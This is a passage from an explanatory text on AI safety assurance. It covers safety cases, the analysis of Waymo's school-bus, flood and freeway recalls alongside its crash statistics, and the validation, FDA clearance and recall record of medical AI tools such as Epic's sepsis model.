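A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this insulin controller is acceptably safe for adults using it at home". The writers break this into smaller claims, perhaps one for each hazard, and explain why these are enough to establish the main claim. They then support each smaller claim with evidence. The evidence that the controller never commands insulin at low glucose might be tests of the pump and an analysis of the code that blocks the command. The writers also state their assumptions,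 such as that the glucose sensor's error stays within a certain range. This lets a critic focus on the weakest point, which in this example is probably the assumption about the sensor.

*When and How Severely* (2026) lays out a small part of such an argument for AI models that plan a car's path. The goal is for the planner to cope acceptably with noise in its sensor data in each scenario. The strategy is to limit both the amount of noise in each scenario and the share of the resulting errors that may be severe. The evidence consists of measured noise thresholds and a breakdown of errors by severity, and the argument lists its assumptions separately. Both limits are necessary because two kinds of noise can produce the same average error while one of them causes severe errors much more often. Spelling out the argument also showed that a single noise limit for all situations was stricter than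 necessary in four of the six scenarios.

Industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases, and standards for AI increasingly rely on them. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, is organised around a safety case. It lists many topics the case must address but sets no maximum crash rate. A UN rule on automated driving, described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), also requires a safety case. In 2022, however, Kroll and Berzins called the assurance cases then in use for AI "ad hoc".

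A safety case can become paperwork that confirms a decision already made. The developer usually writes it, often when the product is nearly finished and has a launch date. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and Leveson has criticised safety cases for this reason. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a box-ticking exercise.

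Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent assessor should try to find flaws in the argument. UL 4600 requires independent assessment. This helps, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser for going along with the poor work. An assessor needs time, expertise, access to the raw evidence, and enough security to say no to the company paying for the assessment.

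The other part of the reply seems stronger the more developers act on it. Developers can state in advance which measurements would show a safety case to be wrong. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators. If the argument depends on the car failing to detect a pedestrian no more than once in a given number of encounters, the developer counts the failures on the road, and a higher rate means the argument no longer holds. ISO 21448 similarly requires monitoring after release, which can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate.

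The rule of three limits which indicators developers can use. Deaths are too rare to give an early warning, so developers have to watch more common events, such as late detections and sudden braking. Using these events in a safety case means assuming that they are linked to deaths, and that link needs separate evidence.

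## Driverless cars: finding and correcting driving faults

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, filed at least five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect in a product already in use. For software, it is often an update sent remotely. For each recall, the company must give NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a report describing the defect, the company's decisions and the remedy, with dates. These reports and the related federal investigations show in unusual detail how a developer finds and corrects unintended behaviour.

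### How driving differs from other uses

Dangerous situations that a single driver rarely meets are common across a large fleet. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first federal investigation described below. At that mileage, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about twice a week. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 77 years. A fleet this size will keep meeting scenarios that are not on the developer's list, however long that list is.

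A driverless car also has very little time to correct a mistake. At 40 miles an hour it covers about 59 feet every second, and unlike a car with a driver-assistance system, it has nobody inside who is supposed to be ready to take over. A hospital can repeat a doubtful test, but the closest a car can come to that is stopping, which is itself dangerous on a freeway.

People outside the car, such as children getting off a school bus or road workers behind cones, bear much of the risk. Unlike passengers, who chose to book the ride, they have no practical way to refuse the risk.

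The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. The pickup was being towed at an odd angle, and both cars mispredicted where it would go. Shared software also makes faults faster to correct. In November 2025, Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days without any garage visits.

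### Why the cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, a folding sign on the driver's side. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some of them set off again too early.

Driving software commonly identifies the objects around the car, predicts what each will do, and chooses a path. Waymo's software also had a feature to keep the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

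NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, describes the consequences. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the new predictions could lead the software to calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The software then put the rule against blocking ahead of the need to stay still, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

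Of the four causes described earlier, this is mostly faulty integration, although ranking the two rules wrongly could also count as a wrong objective. Leveson and Thomas's list of unsafe commands includes one that stops too soon, so an analyst who applied the list to "hold still for the bus" would have found this hazard. Finding the cause would have been harder, because the feature that moved the car was old and the engineers had changed something else. Tests of the prediction software alone might have shown an improvement. To catch the fault before release, Waymo would have needed to run the complete system through school-bus stops and continue each test until the bus left.

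| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the changed software; most cars get it in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is in |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause while studying a rise in such events |
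| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send an update outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars get the update |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time.

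The Atlanta event also happened on 22 September and may be the same one. A car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, passing close to students getting off. This incident, captured on video, was the only one NHTSA had on file when it opened the investigation, but it reasonably inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

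Waymo's report lists 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so, had a fix and planned a recall. The Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. Waymo had already updated the cars by then, so NHTSA's questions may have influenced the formal recall but could not have prompted the repair.

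Waymo declined the district's request without explaining why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. There was already some evidence that the update had not ended the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that, according to the district's lawyer, five violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured the district about software updates. Some of those could have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that does not explain the incidents after 17 November. Austin officials knew of at least three, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

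### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board used video to reconstruct what happened and gives its preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to the remote assistance workers who advise the cars: was this a school bus with active signals? A fourth car drove past. A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind did the same, and there was no crash.

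The software had behaved correctly up to this point, but the worker's mistaken "No" was enough to send the car forward. The NTSB had not explained why the worker gave that answer, and its investigation was still open when it released the account. Leaving too early endangers a child, which is far worse than holding up traffic for a minute or so by waiting unnecessarily. It would be safer to keep the car still for as long as its own cameras detected flashing red lights, whatever the remote worker said, or to require a second worker to agree before it moved.

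The recall's update corrected how the car ranked its rules, but that could not protect the car from a wrong answer sent by a remote worker in Michigan. Any diagram of what can command the car to move should include the remote worker's answers, like the manual doses in the insulin example.

The other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. That comparison is relevant to how much total risk the cars add, but it does not make the behaviour acceptable, and Waymo still recalled the software.

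### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also try to establish what caused these later incidents.

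Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the reply and notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. A query can still lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

The two statements can both be true. If most of the later incidents happened between mid-November 2025 and March 2026, the recall's update was not enough by itself, and something Waymo changed afterwards may have worked. The later incidents may also have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did.

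The claim that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the two periods differ in length. Only about nine weeks separate the wide release of the faulty software from the end of the update. In a hypothetical case with 12 incidents in those nine weeks and 18 in the next 27, 60% of the incidents would come after the update even though the weekly rate had halved. The real numbers are not public. Halving the rate would still be a poor result, because the remedy was supposed to remove the behaviour.

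Waymo's evidence should also be read with care because many events do not lead to citations. The first known event did not, and Austin had counted 19 incidents by the time Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The claim still has some value. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week, and at that rate there would have been about 34 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November. Austin's buses have cameras that record cars passing the stop arm, and the district had good reason to use them. If Waymo's statement is complete and enforcement hasn't weakened, the cars have probably become much better at stopping for school buses, or now encounter far fewer stopped ones.

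### Keeping cars away from floods

Waymo responded to another fault by changing where the cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded stretch that it could not safely cross. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the software might slow the car for a possibly impassable flooded lane but not stop it.

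That same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

A restriction like this can be introduced quickly because nobody has to know why the software kept the car moving. It reduces the number of floods the cars encounter, but it depends on predicting the danger. A weather forecast will not include water from a burst main, and a car that encounters it still has the original fault.

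Temporary restrictions can also become permanent by default. In a report filed on 6 May, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy. This formality is useful because the cars run normally on most days and the company has little commercial reason to hurry.

### Repeated entries into closed freeway lanes

The freeway case is the most worrying of the three, because the same kind of failure recurred after Waymo had restricted the cars, updated them and returned them to freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better information about closures.

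On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Knowing about planned closures would have helped in Phoenix, but the Bay Area cars mishandled the cones themselves. Either the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which a reasonable rule overrode a more important one.

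Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The first version of its report to NHTSA described the planned software only in general terms. By July, the remedy included a software update that improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them above other hazards. The update also slowed any car that detected it might already be in a construction zone, which limits the damage when the first two measures fail. Waymo added checks for planned closures and more help from remote workers. It began updating cars on 16 June, started returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

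California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the department acted because three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided at the Highway 101 site.

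The company then paused all freeway driving, which affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, it filed two more recalls. The first covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and had no finished remedy. The second covers junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo had finished its update for the second recall on 6 November.

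Press reports differ on how many vehicles these recalls covered. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, as does *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), which adds that cars had entered closed lanes 11 times. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. June's federal filing has the same number, so someone probably copied it from there.

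It is unclear whether the June update failed to do what it was designed to do or the November cars met a kind of closure it did not cover. Waymo's description of "unusual circumstances" suggests the second. The difference matters little to a road crew but considerably to the engineers, because a series of similar faults, each patched separately, suggests that the software lacks a reliable general way to tell that a lane is closed.

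### 82% fewer injury crashes

While these faults were occurring, Waymo published strong evidence that its cars crash less than people do. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo's own researchers produced the analysis. An earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and explains the method. For Waymo's cars, the researchers used the crashes that companies must report to NHTSA. For human drivers, they took the number of police-recorded crashes by ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas and divided it by the miles those vehicles drove. They gave more weight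 to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The analysis counts injury crashes regardless of who caused them.

The researchers also raised the human crash rate because, by a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. This correction is reasonable, but it favours Waymo. If the newer analysis uses the same correction, removing it would reduce the 82% to about 74%, which would still support the conclusion.

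The comparison is with average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, many of them in older cars. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that partly addresses the age of the cars, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Swiss Re contributed its own claims data, which makes the result more independent than the crash analysis, but Waymo employees were co-authors.

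Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that reducing total casualties is not enough if the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligence in a person. Kusano and colleagues found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which is evidence against the first concern for pedestrians as a whole. That figure is not reassuring about children around school buses, because they are too small a group to affect it much.

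The average is also weak evidence about deaths. Waymo's 270 million miles are close to the 273 million worked out earlier, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The 270 million miles also cover many versions of the software.

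A driverless fleet can have a low average rate of injury crashes and still repeat a driving fault, because the rate includes only crashes that injure someone and most of these faults have not. As an invented example, if human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. Austin's 19 school-bus incidents would not be among the 194 because they injured no one. If one of them had injured a child, the total would be 195 and the reduction would still round to 82%.

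One crash that does count in the injury figures happened near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a nine-year-old ran into the road between two vehicles in a queue. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The crash closely resembles the SOTIF example of a hidden pedestrian. NHTSA and NTSB opened investigations, but it isn't obvious that the car did anything wrong. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of cars dropping off children, but many would have driven at 17 mph or faster. The injury figures therefore include this crash, which may not involve a fault, but omit the clearest software fault.

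The older research does not cover the freeway closures because Kusano and colleagues studied ordinary streets and excluded freeways. Their paper is therefore not evidence of how the cars behave on freeways.

Videos of the faults are equally weak evidence against the fleet's average safety record. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week, with cameras everywhere, would produce alarming clips for the news even if it were very safe.

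### Choosing between an update, a restriction and a suspension

Once a developer knows about a fault, it can update the software, restrict where or when the cars drive, or suspend the service until it has a solution. Waymo used these measures in different orders.

| Fault | Vehicles in the federal filing | First measure | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update, complete eight weeks after the first known event | More incidents, and a federal query in November 2026 |
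| Driving on into floodwater | 3,791 | Restriction on the same day | Final remedy still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions in April and May, then an update in June | More entries, a state ban and a new recall in November |

Of the three measures (updates, restrictions and suspension), only an update can remove the cause of a fault, but engineers have to diagnose the cause correctly first. New software can also introduce new faults, as the August 2025 release did. A restriction doesn't require a diagnosis, but engineers must know roughly when and where the trigger will occur. If nobody knows that either, suspension may be the only safe choice.

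By this reasoning, a restriction was well suited to the school bus problem, because buses run on timetables and Austin had asked for a restriction. Oddly, a single flooded road led to new limits within a day, while 19 reported bus incidents did not. One likely reason is money, since school journeys overlap with commuting and flooded roads are seldom busy.

Waymo could have made a stronger argument from safety than from money, because keeping its cars off the road moves some trips to human drivers, who crash more. If the restriction had removed 100,000 Waymo miles a week for the eight weeks, human drivers might have driven those 800,000 miles instead. At the invented human rate of four injury crashes per million miles, and with Waymo's 82% reduction, that would have caused between two and three extra injury crashes. The 12 citations in the recall report involved no collisions.

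This argument is stronger than it first seems, but it has two problems. It counts expected injuries on one side and only actual injuries on the other, where none happened to occur, even though a car passing a bus while children cross could kill one of them. It also assumes that Waymo had to withdraw from the whole city. Keeping the cars off streets with bus stops during the half hour when buses use them would have given up far fewer miles of driving. That restriction seems better both for the weeks before the update was ready and for the weeks afterwards when reports were still coming in.

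A fault that returns after a remedy justifies a stronger response, since it casts doubt on the developer's diagnosis and tests as well as on the software. California's order barring Waymo's robotaxis from freeways is an example. It applies to both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) and will stay in force until Waymo proves that it has fixed the problems (*California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards*, Focal News, 2026). The order does not affect city streets. A complete shutdown would have given up the benefits of driving that nobody had found to be faulty.

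### What would show that a fix worked

The American recall system mainly tracks whether vehicles get the remedy. For the June recall, Waymo owes eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Such reports are important for ordinary cars because many owners never bring their vehicles in for repair. Waymo owns its whole fleet and finished updating it within two weeks, so a completion rate of 100% is almost guaranteed and is no evidence that the cars now behave properly.

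Engineers should first try to reproduce the fault by replaying the sensor data from each known event in simulation. The old software should drive off again, and the new software should stay still. If the old software does not fail in the replay, the engineers have probably misunderstood the cause. They should then vary the buses, junctions and waiting times, because software that passes a test built from 12 incidents may still fail in a new situation.

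The second is the failure rate in real use, measured per encounter with a stopped school bus. Miles driven and citation counts can't replace this measure, since a car can drive thousands of miles in July without meeting a school bus. Suppose one encounter in 500 ended in an illegal pass before the update, and a successful fix should cut this by at least 90%, to one in 5,000. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 15,000 encounters without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. If the fleet met 200 stopped buses each school day, that would take 75 school days, or most of a semester. Waymo filed its recall report 23 days after finishing the update, a period that included Thanksgiving.

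The same measurement is harder on freeways, because cars that stay off them don't encounter freeway closures. Waymo would have to rely at first on simulation, closed courses with real cones and supervised drives. California's order appears to allow supervised drives, since it applies to driverless testing. The company could then bring cars back to a few freeways at quiet times and count how many closures they handle correctly before extending the service. In June, Waymo finished updating its fleet four days after the first freeway trips.

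When engineers check whether a software fix has worked, they have to count every illegal pass of a school bus or entry into a closed lane, whatever caused it. If they leave out the ones they attribute to a remote worker or an unusual layout of cones, the fix may look successful while children and road workers face the same danger. They also need to look for new problems the fix creates, such as cars that stay stopped after a bus has left or brake suddenly beside harmless cones.

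Someone other than the developer should be able to check the result. Waymo knows how many stopped school buses its cars met before and after November 2025, and how many they passed. NHTSA can ask for those numbers, but outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars passed stopped buses. As Bot Mutiny notes, the agency's filing marks both the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential.

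## Health care: testing a tool on local patients and after each change

When hospital software fails to give an alert, the failure is harder to notice than a driverless car failing to stop for a school bus, which a camera on the bus can record. Some seriously ill patients die however good their care is, so if a tool fails to flag a patient with sepsis and the patient dies, the death is hard to tell apart from others on the same ward. Staff can usually establish that the tool is at fault only by comparing its output with the outcomes of hundreds of patients.

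A tool that works in one hospital may do badly in another. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from two American institutions. On new images from those institutions, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. On images from a third institution, the figure fell to about 82%. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the original institutions than at the other, and software could identify where an image came from. The model could therefore use an X-ray's source as a clue to the diagnosis, a clue that was useless elsewhere.

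The mix of patients at a single hospital can also change. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed who its patients were and the software was giving false warnings, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021).

The outcomes a model is trained to predict also depend on the treatment patients received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients that predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. In the records, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have discharged patients who needed the most care.

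### How often an alert is right

Tests of medical software usually report sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. A nurse who gets an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on both rates and on how common the condition is.

Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity runs on 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

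| | 7% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those patients) | 56 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of those patients) | 93 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 56 of 149, or 38% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

Both hospitals use the same software, with the same two published rates, but staff in the second get about six false alerts for every correct one and will probably start to ignore the alerts. Real hospitals also differ in other ways. For example, if one has milder cases, the tool's sensitivity is likely to be lower there.

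Successful treatment can make the tool look less accurate. Suppose, using the same numbers, that the tool predicts which patients will deteriorate, the first hospital acts on every alert, and prompt treatment prevents half of the 56 correctly predicted deteriorations. The records now contain only 28 alerts followed by a deterioration, so 19% of alerts appear to be right. They show 42 deteriorations, of which the tool flagged 28, so its apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%. If engineers retrain the tool on those records, it will learn that patients like the 28 whose deterioration was prevented are at low risk.

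### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of a large share of Americans, supplied hospitals with a model that repeatedly scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it, relying mostly on Epic's own figures. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

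Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and gave alerts for 18% of all inpatients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) still cites those two figures as a leading example of failure in real use. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model did better than chance, since it caught 33% of the sepsis cases and alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught 18%. But it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

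*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a later study by Kamran and colleagues (2024), suggests that the model depended partly on what doctors already suspected. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time using scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. An alert has little value after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood, and using only scores from before that order, the model did about as well as chance.

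These results are for an old version of the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic had also started advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. That advice addresses the right problem, but each hospital still has to check whether the retrained model works.

Later evidence on other sepsis tools is more encouraging. Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a tool called COMPOSER, the in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative fall of 17%. The study measured deaths, which the hospitals wanted to reduce, but it was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in care could explain some of the fall.

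### What clearance by the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, had not reviewed the original Epic model. The FDA has three main routes to market. The 510(k) route requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for devices that could cause serious injury or illness. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that reached the market by July 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

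The 510(k) route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. The older product it is compared with may also have had little clinical testing, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one generation of products to the next. For about a third of AI devices cleared this way, the line of comparisons goes back to a product without AI.

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission. They found the registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, a method likely to miss trials that began after clearance. The true number is probably higher than three, but even if it were several times higher, few of the devices would have had such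 a trial. Some devices, such as software that measures the width of a blood vessel, don't need one because they mainly have to measure correctly.

### Recalls of AI devices

Three research teams besides Lin and colleagues have used the FDA's public records to study recalls of AI devices: Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*; Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*; and Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. The four teams' totals differ because they used different lists of devices, closing dates and ways of counting.

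| Study | Design | Devices | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Matched devices to recalls listed in November 2024 | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | Measured time from authorisation to recall, up to August 2024 | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not the measure used |
| Lin and colleagues | Reviewed FDA summaries, adverse events and recalls | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
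| Chen and colleagues | Compared recorded causes with those for other devices | 878 | Not the measure used | 162 |

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls, or 43%, came within a year of clearance. Only about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year.

The 43% seems to reflect a real early cluster of recalls, even though many AI devices are too new to have had a late one. After allowing for different lengths of follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five. About two-fifths of the five-year total therefore falls in the first year, compared with roughly one-fifth if the risk were constant. Lee and colleagues think the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. Another possible explanation is that thousands of new users find faults that no reasonable test would have found.

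### Does missing evidence cause recalls?

In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues' raw figures seem consistent with this. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one.

Most of that threefold difference disappears once Ren and colleagues account for other features of the devices. They estimate that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study (95% interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% chance if it had one (1.2% to 12.7%). The two intervals overlap almost completely. Where the FDA's public documents left it unclear whether a study existed, the estimated rate of recall was 1.39 times as high, but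 the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower rate to one more than three times as high. Only 43 devices were recalled, which is too few for any statistical method to give much more precise estimates.

Hardware is one likely reason for the shrinkage. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but 2.1% of those that were software alone. If scanner makers report clinical studies less often than makers of pure software, devices without reported studies will have more recalls for faulty scanner parts, even if a study would not have prevented those recalls.

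Sales may also affect the number of recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Those companies probably sell more units, and a fault is more likely to be found when more hospitals use a device. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company but not for how much each device was used. A company may also have studies on file that are missing from the public summary.

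Ren and colleagues' analysis could understate the effect too. Their method is designed to pull weak associations towards zero. It also adjusts for problems reported after release. If poor testing leads to those problems and the problems lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for.

Poor evidence before release probably leads to some recalls, but nobody has shown how many. The case for requiring clinical evidence doesn't depend on the recall figures, because a hospital without such evidence can't tell whether the tool works on patients, even if it is never recalled.

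### Many recalls are not about the AI

Lin and colleagues' list of reasons for recall includes low battery life, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that caused marks on head scans. They attribute 85 of the 113 recalls (75%) to software, but most of the software examples concern the program around the model, such as systems that failed to start promptly, lost data or brought up the wrong patient's images. One device was recalled for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, which is much closer to what people imagine an AI recall to be. Five devices accounted for 61 of the 113 recalls, and one of those five accounted for 27.

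Chen and colleagues found that software design was the recorded cause of 42% of AI device recalls, compared with 7% for 510(k) devices generally and 32% for other devices that involve software, which is the fairer comparison. None of the FDA's categories of cause refers to training data or a model's accuracy, and companies were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls. Lee and colleagues classed 109 of their 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, but a false result can have an ordinary cause, such as the badly made chemical probes that one manufacturer in Lin and colleagues' list released.

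For these reasons, recall counts include many faults unrelated to AI. They also omit some AI-related faults. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and a model that slowly gets worse at one hospital may never prompt a recall.

In Ren and colleagues' data, the most commonly reported problem with recalled devices was that people used them in ways the manufacturer did not expect. This affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices, and better training data would not prevent it.

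### Testing on local patients

A hospital can start local validation by running the tool on last year's patient records and comparing the output with what happened to those patients. The main risk is that the test gives the tool information earlier than it would have been available in practice. For example, the records may list a blood result under the time when a nurse drew the sample, even though the result arrived two hours later.

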